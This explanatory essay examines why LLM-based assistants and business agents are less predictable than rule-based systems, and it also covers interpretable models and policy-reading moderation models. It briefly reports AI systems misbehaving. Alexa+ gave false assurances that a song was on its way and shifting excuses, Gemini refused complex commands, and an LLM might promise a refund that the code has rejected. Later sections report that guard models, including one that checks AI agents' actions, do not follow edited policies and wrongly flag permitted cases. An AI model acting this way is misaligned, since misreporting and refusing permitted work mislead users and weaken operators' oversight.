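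Tuohy also liked how Alexa+ handled loose requests such as "I want it dimmer in here and warmer", and named it the smart home software pick of the year. But Alexa+ could not reliably run a routine for making coffee, and gave a different explanation almost every time. Tuohy wrote that the old assistants would generally turn on the lights if the user got the name exactly right, while the new ones were inconsistent with lights, timers, music and routines.

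Alarms were another weak point. 9to5Mac's *Amazon’s rocky Alexa+ launch might justify Apple’s slow pace with next-gen Siri* quotes Kevin Roose of The New York Times, who found that Alexa+ was "noticeably worse than the original Alexa at some basic tasks" and had ignored requests to cancel an alarm. According to Futurism, Roose complained that he could no longer reliably set and cancel alarms, a core use of the product.

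In the summer of 2026, David Pogue, writing as pogueman, tested Alexa+ on 135 tasks for *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, and it got about half of them right. It moved calendar appointments and ordered an Uber flawlessly, but when Pogue chose Grubhub for a food order, it kept asking whether to use Grubhub or Uber Eats. Amazon replied that most customers had a better experience and that it had begun fixing several of the bugs. Pogue took many of the tasks from Amazon's list of things to try, which advertises unusual features such as making a podcast. His test is therefore a fair check of Amazon's marketing but probably overstates how often everyday commands fail.

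These reviews also compare the new assistants with older ones that had faults of their own. The Consumer Reports reviewer had found the old Alexa increasingly buggy and had started moving the family's devices to other systems. Del Rey also thought it had got worse, and SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?* describes the older Google Home as "particularly messy". Dhruv Jain of the University of Michigan told Tuohy that his research had also found newer assistants less reliable, but the article gives no error rates. Goldman reports that customers use Alexa tens of millions of times an hour, so even one extra failure per 1,000 uses would mean at least 10,000 more failures every hour.

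### Why a command works one day and fails the next

In The Star's *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025), Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa, blamed a clash between the old Alexa's "rule-based, deterministic algorithms" and LLMs, which are "stochastic", meaning partly random. Amazon also explained that LLMs do not inherently support APIs, so its engineers had to build a new architecture to connect them to tens of thousands of services and devices. Riedl mentioned both problems to Tuohy, along with the risk that a system that accepts freer language will misinterpret it. These three causes are separate and need different remedies.

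Random sampling is the easiest to remove. The temperature setting *T* raises the probability of each possible continuation to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that the LLM chooses between just two complete calls, one for the kitchen light and one for the counter light. It gives the right call a probability of 90% for one request, but only 40% for another that is worded more awkwardly.

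| Request | Wrong calls at temperature 1 | Wrong calls at temperature 0.5 | Wrong calls at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right call has a probability of 90% | 10% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Right call has a probability of 40% | 60% | 69% | 100% |

At temperature zero, the LLM always selects the most likely option. This fixes the first request, which failed only when random sampling picked the less likely call. The second request now fails every time, because the LLM misinterprets it and had occasionally succeeded only when sampling happened to pick the right call. Users can at least learn to reword a request that fails consistently.

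If a kitchen has two lights, changing the LLM's sampling temperature won't help it work out which one the speaker meant. Misread commands therefore need another remedy, such as better training or asking the user to clarify.

An LLM can understand a request and still make a mistake when it calls the device's software. The old Alexa sent a command that a programmer had already written and tested, but an LLM has to write the call itself and get every detail right. Setting the temperature to zero prevents such a mistake only when the LLM's most likely version of the call is correct. Ordinary code can check the call before sending it and reject one that has a missing detail or names a device the household does not own, but it would still accept a valid call to the wrong light.

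Even at temperature zero, a command can produce different results on different days. The rounding differences that Thinking Machines Lab traced can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Perhaps more often, the input itself differs, because it may include earlier conversation or a changed list of devices. The firm may also have updated the model. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, Alexa+ sends each request to whichever model or service suits it best, so similar requests may go to different models. Tuohy's coffee machine could have failed for any of these reasons, so the varied excuses do not prove that random sampling was the cause.

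Some failures have nothing to do with the LLM's choice of call. Pogue asked for Dave Brubeck's "Take Five" and got other jazz instead. Hours of troubleshooting revealed that Alexa+ had Pogue's Spotify account listed as free, and free accounts cannot play individual songs on request. The LLM's repeated assurances that the right song was on its way made the problem harder to find.

Training can also improve one skill while making another worse. A former Amazon scientist told Goldman that when the music team trained the LLM on its own examples, it could get worse at controlling the home. Finding a balance across 12 areas was "almost a lottery". This is the CACE principle from Google's engineers, applied to a whole product. In the old Alexa, a programmer could change the rules for playing music without affecting the lights. An Amazon spokesperson called the former scientists' information "dated".

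Amazon and Google could reduce the randomness, but that would make the bedtime stories they advertise worse. Google divides the work between two systems. According to Anish Kattukaran, its head of product for the home, a more tightly constrained version of Gemini handles most requests today, and the freer Gemini Live should eventually run everything. Another option is to let the old software handle plain commands and pass only the rest to the LLM. One of Goldman's sources, a former Alexa manager, thought Amazon would need both the old software and the LLM for a while, but said senior managers did not want to consider it.

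Riedl thinks the firms accepted the loss of reliability because they want assistants that can combine services for tasks nobody has programmed. Jain framed the choice as whether that wider range is worth more than a "100 percent accurate" older system. The older assistants were less accurate than that, since they misheard people and rejected reasonable requests. But users could learn which wordings worked, and someone who only wants to switch off a light gains little from the wider range.

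### The assistants in late 2026

A year after the launch of Gemini for Home, Google was still repairing basic functions. Keverenge (2026), in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*, reports that an early November update made Gemini less likely to refuse complex commands and fixed rare cases in which it had not set a sleep timer. When several devices fit a request, Gemini can now ask which one the user means, which addresses misreading directly but adds a question.

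Later that month Google finished speeding up common commands for all early-access users. It also fixed a fault in which Gemini could lose track of the conversation, according to *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026). If someone switched off the living room lights and then asked to turn them back on, Gemini would fail to identify which lights they meant. Another fault had caused Gemini to respond that nothing was playing when someone asked it to stop the music.

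Opinions had started to improve by then. Steele (2026), in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users*, describes a Reddit user who expected the upgrade to go badly but was impressed by how fast it switched lights on and off. Most reports over the previous year had been complaints. Grush (2026), in *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, writes that even older Google speakers had improved dramatically after early problems. However, one cheap smart plug stopped working, and a JBL display that stayed on Google Assistant after the switch failed to understand requests more often than before.

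Households that move to Gemini for Home cannot return to Google Assistant, which will shut down on 2 August 2027, according to Schenck's *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (2026). Amazon's customers can still switch from Alexa+ back to the old Alexa in at least some places. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), a German reviewer with many Echo speakers describes switching Alexa+ off after a week. The old Alexa's limited understanding had often annoyed him, but he had used it for lights, timers, alarms, shopping lists and radio, where he just needed it to work.

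### Agentforce and the return of fixed steps

Businesses face a similar choice when they let an LLM deal with their customers. Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, offers a product called Agentforce for building AI agents that do this work. In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce executives had begun telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on LLMs. The report quoted Sanjana Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, as saying that the company had "more trust in the LLM a year ago", according to Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*

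LLMs sometimes dropped instructions. Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business, told Morgan that models reason less consistently as a process becomes more complex. Even a model that follows each instruction 99% of the time will, if its lapses are independent, follow every instruction in a list of ten only about 90% of the time, and in a list of 20 about 82% of the time. Thattai said that 90% consistency was "not okay" in financial services or healthcare. Morgan notes that Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, had put the accuracy of its agents at around 93%, or about 70 mistakes in every 1,000 tasks.

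Thattai rejected the idea that Salesforce had lost trust in LLMs. He said the company had maintained from the start that "the LLM alone is not sufficient", and that an agent also needs a customer's data, a dependable way to carry out processes, and tools for oversight. This is compatible with Parulekar's remark, since a firm can combine LLMs with fixed logic from the start and later shift more of the work to the logic. Thattai also said that Salesforce's products had been shaped by what it learned as customers moved from experiments to daily use. The company has a commercial reason to stress the limits of LLMs, because it sells the software that surrounds them.

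Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) describes a division of labour in which LLMs interpret what people want and fixed logic carries out critical actions. With a feature called Agent Script, a business can set its workflows, rules, API connections and security controls in advance and leave the conversation to the LLM. Adecco, a staffing firm, uses an agent of this kind to assess job candidates. Candidates can talk to it freely, but the agent has to follow the underlying procedure exactly.

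Suppose the shop from the complaints example gives refunds for 30 days after delivery. If the shop puts this limit only in the LLM's instructions, a persuasive customer might get a refund on day 45, or the LLM might overlook the limit in a long list. With fixed logic, the LLM identifies the refund request and the order number in the customer's message. Ordinary code then looks up the delivery date and issues the refund only if no more than 30 days have passed. The shop can test the code on days 30 and 31 and know what it will do for every order.

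The LLM can still cause mistakes before or after that check. It may copy the wrong order number, so the code applies the rule correctly to the wrong purchase. It may classify a refund request as a general complaint, so the check never runs. Its reply may also include a promise that the money is coming after the code has rejected the refund. The shop could prevent this last mistake by having the code send a standard message for every refusal, though these messages would sound less natural.

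## Are written rules more predictable, and do they cost accuracy?

A single written rule, such as the shop's 30-day refund limit, is easy to predict, but large sets of rules can behave in ways their writers never imagined. On some kinds of data, a model that people can read is also nearly as accurate as one they can't. So the common belief that a firm gives up predictability and gains accuracy when it replaces written rules with a learned model doesn't always hold.

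### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. On 1 August it lost more than $460 million through a fault in hand-written code that ran for about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the American markets regulator, reconstructs what went wrong in Knight's order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges:

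1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not test Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012 Knight added code for a new stock exchange programme. This code reused a flag, an on/off marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. A technician copied the new code, which was meant to replace Power Peg, to seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the eighth.

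When flagged orders reached the eighth server, they started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept trading. 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, so the flag started Power Peg there too.

An engineer could have read every line involved and, from the new code alone, correctly predicted what seven of the eight servers would do. To predict the eighth, the engineer would also have needed to know that the flag used to mean something else, that the counter had been moved, and that the new code had not been copied to that server. Each of the eight servers could hold old or new code, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible arrangements, and Knight had planned for flagged orders to arrive under only one of them.

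People may understand each rule in a system much larger than the shop's three lines and still not foresee what the rules will do together. Google's search engineers predicted their own ranking's first result only 70% of the time, even though the software was working correctly.

Simple safeguards could have limited Knight's losses. The SEC criticised the firm for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and for lacking a firm-wide financial limit that would automatically stop trading. Neither safeguard requires anyone to foresee how the router will fail. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

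### Robodebt's short, readable rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed even though anyone could predict what its central rule would do. From 2015 to 2019, the government used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the system divided their income for the whole year by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result did not match what they had reported.

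Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. The rule spreads the year's total of A$26,000 evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight. The student seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, and gets a debt notice.

This error came from the averaging rule itself, not from an unexpected interaction between rules. An expert witness to the later Royal Commission pointed out in The Conversation (*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*) that the method assumed steady earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and others without regular full-time hours. Tribunals repeatedly rejected the averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued.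 By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, the Law Society Journal reports.

Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Information Age reports 526,000 people received notices, which may be a wider count. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving a notice. Its 2023 report called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

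The rule's simplicity helped people show that it was wrong. A tribunal could judge the method without investigating how a model had scored one person. When the government gave in, it could cancel every debt that relied on averaging, because all of them contained the same error. A learned model might have made fewer mistakes, but they would have been harder to find. Still, officials had kept using the rule even though they could read it and had good reason to distrust it.

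### Breiman's two cultures and Rudin's reply

The second half of the belief, that accurate models have to be opaque, owes much to the statistician Leo Breiman. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Breiman compared nature to a box that turns inputs into outcomes. One culture, which he thought included 98% of statisticians, assumes that a certain kind of formula, such as a weighted sum, describes what happens inside the box, and uses data to estimate the numbers in the formula. The other treats the contents as unknown and looks for whatever function best predicts new outcomes. Breiman argued that if the assumed formula fits badly, its weights are reliable information about the statistician's model but not about nature.

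Breiman had invented the *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. He gave a single tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and a forest an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He thought simple, interpretable functions were usually not the most accurate.

*Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Rudin says that complex and simple methods often differ little in accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past offences. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a learned list of three rules using only age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those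 of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

COMPAS also shows that people's ability to read a system depends on whether they have access to it. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. Defendants can't inspect the formula because it is a trade secret.

Rudin also objects to comparing models on a fixed set of data, because this leaves out what a team gains by reading the results to find and correct mistakes in the data. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data, and the team gained far more from such corrections.

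### Recent tests on tables

*Tabular data* are data in rows and columns, such as a bank's list of payments. Among the most accurate readable models for them are *generalised additive models*, which learn a separate curve for each feature and add up the results:

score = starting value + f₁(feature 1) + f₂(feature 2) + …

Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) adds terms for selected pairs of features, and a person can view each of these terms as a heat map.

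*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. TabArena, a larger and more recent public benchmark, is less favourable to additive models. It ranks models by Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a lead of 400 points means the higher-rated model should win ten times for every loss. The October 2026 ratings below come from *TabAbax* (2026), a developer's report on a different model. *Classification* means choosing a category, such as fraud, and *regression* here means predicting a number, such as a price.

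| Model | Can people read it? | Classification (38 datasets) | Regression (13 datasets) | All 51 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model for tables | No | 1,920 | 2,395 | 1,957 |
| XGBoost, many small decision trees | No | 1,365 | 1,444 | 1,359 |
| EBM | Largely | 1,302 | 1,150 | 1,254 |
| Linear model | Yes | 1,070 | 435 | 988 |

By these ratings, XGBoost should beat the EBM on about 59% of classification datasets, which fits Rudin's view reasonably well. It should beat the EBM on 84% of regression datasets. Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 98% of datasets overall. In June 2025, when *TabArena* (2025) listed a neural network called RealMLP at the top, the best model led the EBM by 277 points. By October 2026, the lead was 703 points.

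Elo ratings don't measure the size of a win. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 20.6% below the EBM's, 17.8% below XGBoost's and 4.4% below Kumo-Tabular's. As a rough guide, if the EBM's error is 100, XGBoost's is about 97 and Kumo-Tabular's about 83. A hospital might accept the EBM's higher error to get a model its doctors can check. A payment firm has less reason to, since a slightly worse model can block many more honest customers.

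The foundation models make predictions for a new table by taking labelled rows from it as part of their input. *TabAbax* warns that mislabelled or outdated rows can make the predictions worse without any visible sign.

The comparison also depends on what counts as readable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and heat maps of models like the EBM are often too irregular to check against knowledge of the subject. Koike's alternative restricts the effect of each pair of features to one simple shape. On six benchmarks, it performed as well as ordinary additive models but slightly worse than those that let pairs take any shape. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs*, report that different ways of training additive models can produce contradictory explanations.

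A firm that wants a readable model may also have to try several. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Properties of the dataset helped predict which method would do best for regression, but not for classification.

### Images, sound and text

Rudin makes an exception for images, speech and some language tasks. A column headed "age" means the same thing in every row, but the 4,000th pixel of a photo may show a petal in one picture and the sky in the next. Moving the camera a little changes nearly every pixel but not what the picture shows. A short rule about individual pixels cannot describe a flower, so the model has to build its own features first.

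An engineer could attach a readable weighted sum to those learned features, as Google's 2013 photo search did in its last layer. But the features have no names, and neither do the numbers in Stripe's payment embeddings. Rudin hopes researchers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but accepts that interpretability is much harder even to define for images.

### The asthma rule

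The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a neural network was more accurate than logistic regression on one dataset, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor.

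Another program learned readable rules from the records, including one that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to lower their death rate below that of the others. But a hospital that used this prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent home people who needed that treatment.

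The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern, that asthma lowered risk. The researchers knew several ways to fix this, such as removing asthma from the data and retraining, but they still judged the network too risky because they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received more intensive care, the network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could find the weight and change it.

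The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model that treated asthma as protective predicted their deaths more accurately and had a higher AUC. But AUC measured how well a model predicted outcomes under existing care, and the hospital needed to know what would happen if it changed that care. For this reason, the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describe the unedited model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

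Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model, an additive model that included pairs of features, on the records of 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The 1990s neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model roughly matched the neural network.

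The asthma pattern was now visible as a single term in a sum. Doctors could remove the term or replace it with their own estimate. In this model a starting value of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%, and the formula from the shop's complaint model turns the total into a probability. Being 86 years old adds 0.35. With invented values for asthma, and all other terms at zero, the correction looks like this:

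| Asthma term | Total score | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3, as learned | −2.15 | 10% |
| 0, term removed | −1.85 | 14% |
| +0.3, set by doctors | −1.55 | 18% |

Removing the term only makes the model ignore asthma. If asthma raises an untreated patient's risk, someone has to choose a positive value for the term, because it can't be estimated from the records. Retraining could also shift the pattern onto related features.

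The new model exposed patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, perhaps because those patients sought help earlier. The earlier rule learner had found no rule about chest pain, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, so reading all its rules would not have revealed the problem. A model's size also limits what people can check. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has 4,456 terms. The team examined it one patient at a time, looking at the terms that most raised that patient's risk.

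*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that interpretable models cannot handle many real problems well. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. The pneumonia case doesn't refute that argument, but it shows that accuracy on old records may be a poor measure of results for future patients.

### Explanations added afterwards

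A firm can also keep an opaque model and add a separate method to explain its decisions. One method, LIME, makes many small changes to an input, records how the output changes and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Another, SHAP, divides a prediction among the features. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) warns that such explanations may not match the model's actual reasoning.

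A fraud model might block payments over $500 from accounts less than a week old. It would then block a $510 payment from an account opened two days ago. Slightly lowering the amount would reverse the decision, but changing the account's age by a day would not, so an explanation based on small changes would include only the amount. The customer might conclude that $510 is always too much, even though the payment would also have gone through five days later.

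Rudin describes a worse case, in which the explanation uses a feature that the model does not. A model might predict arrests from age and criminal history. Because both are correlated with race in American data, a second model could reproduce most of its predictions from race. An explanation based on the second model would then wrongly state that the first rated someone as high-risk for being Black. Even if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are.

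These methods can still help developers. Rudin mentions a neural network for X-rays that had learned to rely on the word "portable" printed on some of the images, and thinks either an interpretable model or an added explanation would have revealed the fault. A developer who suspects this can erase the word and run the network again, but someone who has been refused a loan can't test an explanation this way.

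### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act treats some written rules differently from learned models. Its introductory text says the definition of an AI system should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons" to carry out operations automatically. Robodebt's division by 26 would therefore probably fall outside the Act, despite the harm it did. Other systems that use written rules may still be covered. The same text includes systems that draw inferences from knowledge encoded by experts, and a payment rule that relies on a learned risk score does not consist solely of human rules.

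The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. These include judging whether a person is creditworthy, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. A bank could therefore use similar models on the same customer's data and face the high-risk duties for the loan decision but not for the fraud check. For high-risk uses, Article 86 entitles people to a clear explanation of the system's role in most decisions that significantly affect them.

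The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to both hand-written rules and learned models. It restricts decisions made solely by computer if they have legal or similarly serious effects, and gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. An explanation produced by a second model could fail to meet this requirement if it describes factors that the first model did not use.

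US federal law gives people a right to an explanation of credit decisions, but not of automated decisions in general. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific main reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low, whether the score came from a written points table or a neural network.

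## Learned models that write or read explicit rules

A firm that wants readable rules can have an LLM write them as computer code. The code then runs without the LLM, and people can read and test it like any other code. Alternatively, the firm's staff can write a policy in ordinary language for an LLM to read each time it makes a decision. People can read the policy, but the LLM still determines what it means in each case.

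### How AlphaEvolve searches for programs

AlphaEvolve is a system from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that improves programs by trial and error. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that an engineer first supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring function that runs any version and returns one or more numbers. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

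1. It picks an earlier program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other good programs and their scores.
2. An LLM proposes a change, usually as a passage to find and new text to replace it.
3. AlphaEvolve makes the change, runs the new program and scores it.
4. It stores the program and its score in the database for later rounds.

The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps varied ones, because repeatedly adjusting the current best program can stop producing improvements. An LLM's bad suggestions do little harm, since a program that doesn't work gets a poor score. To save time, engineers can run easy tests first and slower ones only on programs that pass.

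### Seven lines of code in Google's data centres

Google's scheduling software, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if half its processors are idle. Google used an early version of AlphaEvolve to improve the formula that ranks the available machines for each job. The resulting rule is seven lines long. If a job would take a share *c* of a machine's free processors and a share *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

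score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, though it also weighs other aims. For example, a job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory might have three machines to choose from:

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 4 | 80 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |
| C | 20 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

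The last two terms of the formula add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they differ. Machine B therefore does badly, because the job would use half its processors and leave most of its memory free. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room, so C beats A. An engineer can work all this out from the code. Before scoring, Borg excludes machines that can't run the job, so a bad score can't result in the job going to one of them.

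But nobody could tell from the formula how much capacity it would save across all of Google's data centres. Google measured the savings in a simulator, using recent workloads that had not been used in the search, and then in the real data centres. The formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

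The announcement lists the advantages of readable code as "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment". Novikov and colleagues add that Google chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network by rewarding it for good placements. They write that the code also performed better, but they give no figures for the comparison. Seven lines of arithmetic are easier to predict than a neural network, but readers have only Google's word that choosing them did not reduce performance.

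### Rules for caches and for start-up founders

A cache holds copies of data in fast storage and must delete something when it fills up. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) used a similar search to find rules for what to delete. For each of eight recorded workloads, a small LLM wrote 500 candidate rules over 20 rounds, using the best two so far as examples. Each winning rule matched or beat all 14 standard methods on the workload used to find it.

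The rules did not always do as well on other workloads. One beat all 14 methods on 64% of the workloads in its collection, but another did so on only 14%. Because the search fits a rule to data, the rule can perform worse under distribution shift even though it is ordinary code.

One of the rules gives an item 20 points for each past use, subtracts a point for every 500 bytes of its size, subtracts 40 points if the cache has not recently deleted the same item, and makes several more adjustments like these. Anyone can compute the score, but the search produced the numbers, so it is hard to explain why the penalty is 40 and not 30. Graham made the same complaint about the points in spam filters.

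LLMs can also write rules for predictions about people. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) asked an LLM for rules that pick out start-up founders likely to succeed. One rule checks whether a founder went to one of the world's top 50 universities and has previously sold a company or listed one on a stock exchange. They kept rules that matched between 1% and 50% of founders and did significantly better than chance, then used logistic regression to give each rule a weight. The finished system runs without an LLM and always makes the same prediction for the same founder.

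They tested it on 4,500 founders, 9% of whom had succeeded. *Precision* is the share of the founders picked who succeeded, and F₀.₅ combines precision P and recall R, with more weight on precision:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

The last column below uses this formula to work out the recall.

| Method | Precision | F₀.₅ | Recall implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by an LLM | 37.5% | 25.0% | 11% |
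| GPT-4o judging each founder | 30.0% | 25.7% | 16% |
| GPT-5 judging each founder | 59.0% | 16.2% | 4% |

The founders the rules picked succeeded more often than those GPT-4o picked, but the rules missed more of the successful founders. The comparison may overstate how well the rules performed, because the researchers seem to have selected the rules using the outcomes of all 4,500 founders, including those in the test. Still, readable code came close to an LLM here. This was possible because each founder's record already had separate fields for degrees, jobs and company sizes. Code could not easily apply such rules to a founder's letter.

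### Code that nobody can score or read

AlphaEvolve needs a program that can score every candidate automatically, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments. The score also has to measure the right thing. A search scored on the old pneumonia records would probably keep the misleading asthma rule. A doctor could delete that rule from a short program but might overlook it in a long one.

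AlphaEvolve can develop programs hundreds of lines long, while its predecessor, FunSearch, was limited to 10 or 20 lines. One of AlphaEvolve's programs searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. It adds random noise to its calculations and repeatedly tightens and loosens a limit on the size of the numbers. An engineer could read every line without knowing which method the program would find. This matters little in mathematics, because anyone can check that a method gives the right answer and count its steps. There would be no such test for a fraud check of the same length, so its owner would have to estimate its errors from data, as with a learned model.

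Checking is also easier when new code must do exactly what old code did. AlphaEvolve made part of a transformer 32% faster by rewriting code that another program had generated and that was not meant for people to edit. Google compared the new code's outputs with the original's on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the new code was correct for every possible input. Engineers who want shorter programs can have another LLM grade each candidate for simplicity, though the grade is then a learned model's estimate of what people will find readable.

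### A model that reads the policy

The second design suits decisions that are hard to write as code, such as whether a post breaks a website's rules. A conventional moderation model learns from posts that people have labelled according to those rules, not from the text of the rules, so a new policy requires new labels and retraining.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models that each take a written policy and a post as input and return a verdict with its reasoning. Developers can use any policy they like. In March 2026 the company added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

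An edit to the policy takes effect with the next post. If the shop used such a model to sort its messages, it could add "A customer who thanks us for a refund is not complaining" without labeling or retraining anything. But unlike an edit to the shop's rule list, this one might affect any message, because the policy is part of every input. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that even minor changes in wording or presentation can alter decisions about the same content. The shop would therefore need to compare results before and after the edit, as Google's engineers do with retrained models.

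The model still learns from training how to interpret a policy. OpenAI developed the approach in an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. That training, rather than the policy, determines how the model applies a word like "unsolicited" to a particular post. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) therefore gives advice that wouldn't apply to ordinary code. It recommends that policy writers avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", include examples close to the boundary, and aim for 400 to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words. Adding more policies to the same prompt slightly lowers accuracy.

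### Does the model follow an edited policy?

To test whether a model applies the written rules it is given, researchers can delete the rule that a piece of content breaks, which should change the verdict to safe. *LPG* (2026) reports that one small general-purpose model changed its verdict in 64% of such cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. A model built specifically to apply policies changed its verdict in only 36%.

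*Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a similar test of a model that checks the actions of AI agents. The researchers edited rules without retraining the model, and chose 30 actions for which the edit reversed the right answer. The model's verdict on compliance was right both before and after the edit for 21 of them. When the researchers cut the time an agent may keep data from 90 days to 30, the model still classified all six affected actions as compliant. Its separate safety verdict was right for those six, but wrongly labelled six permitted 14-day cases as unsafe. A line of code comparing the number of days with 30 would have got all 12 right.

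Models given a written policy may still rely partly on what they learned earlier. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) had two small open models judge content without a policy, then with looser or stricter policies. Under the looser policies, the models still removed 20% to 49% of the content they had first removed. Under the stricter ones, they still allowed up to 90% of what they had first allowed. These figures probably overstate the problem, because they seem to include items for which the first decision was also right under the new policy.

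*SingGuard* (2026) also finds that putting a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will adapt to it. Its developers trained their model on the same content under different policies, recalculating the right answer for each one. This should make the model rely more on the policy in the prompt, but the ability to adapt still comes from training.

Long policies are harder still for models to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations and asked which rules each conversation broke. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list was right. The table compares results for separate rules, rules with exceptions and conditions, and rules written in the terms of an invented framework.

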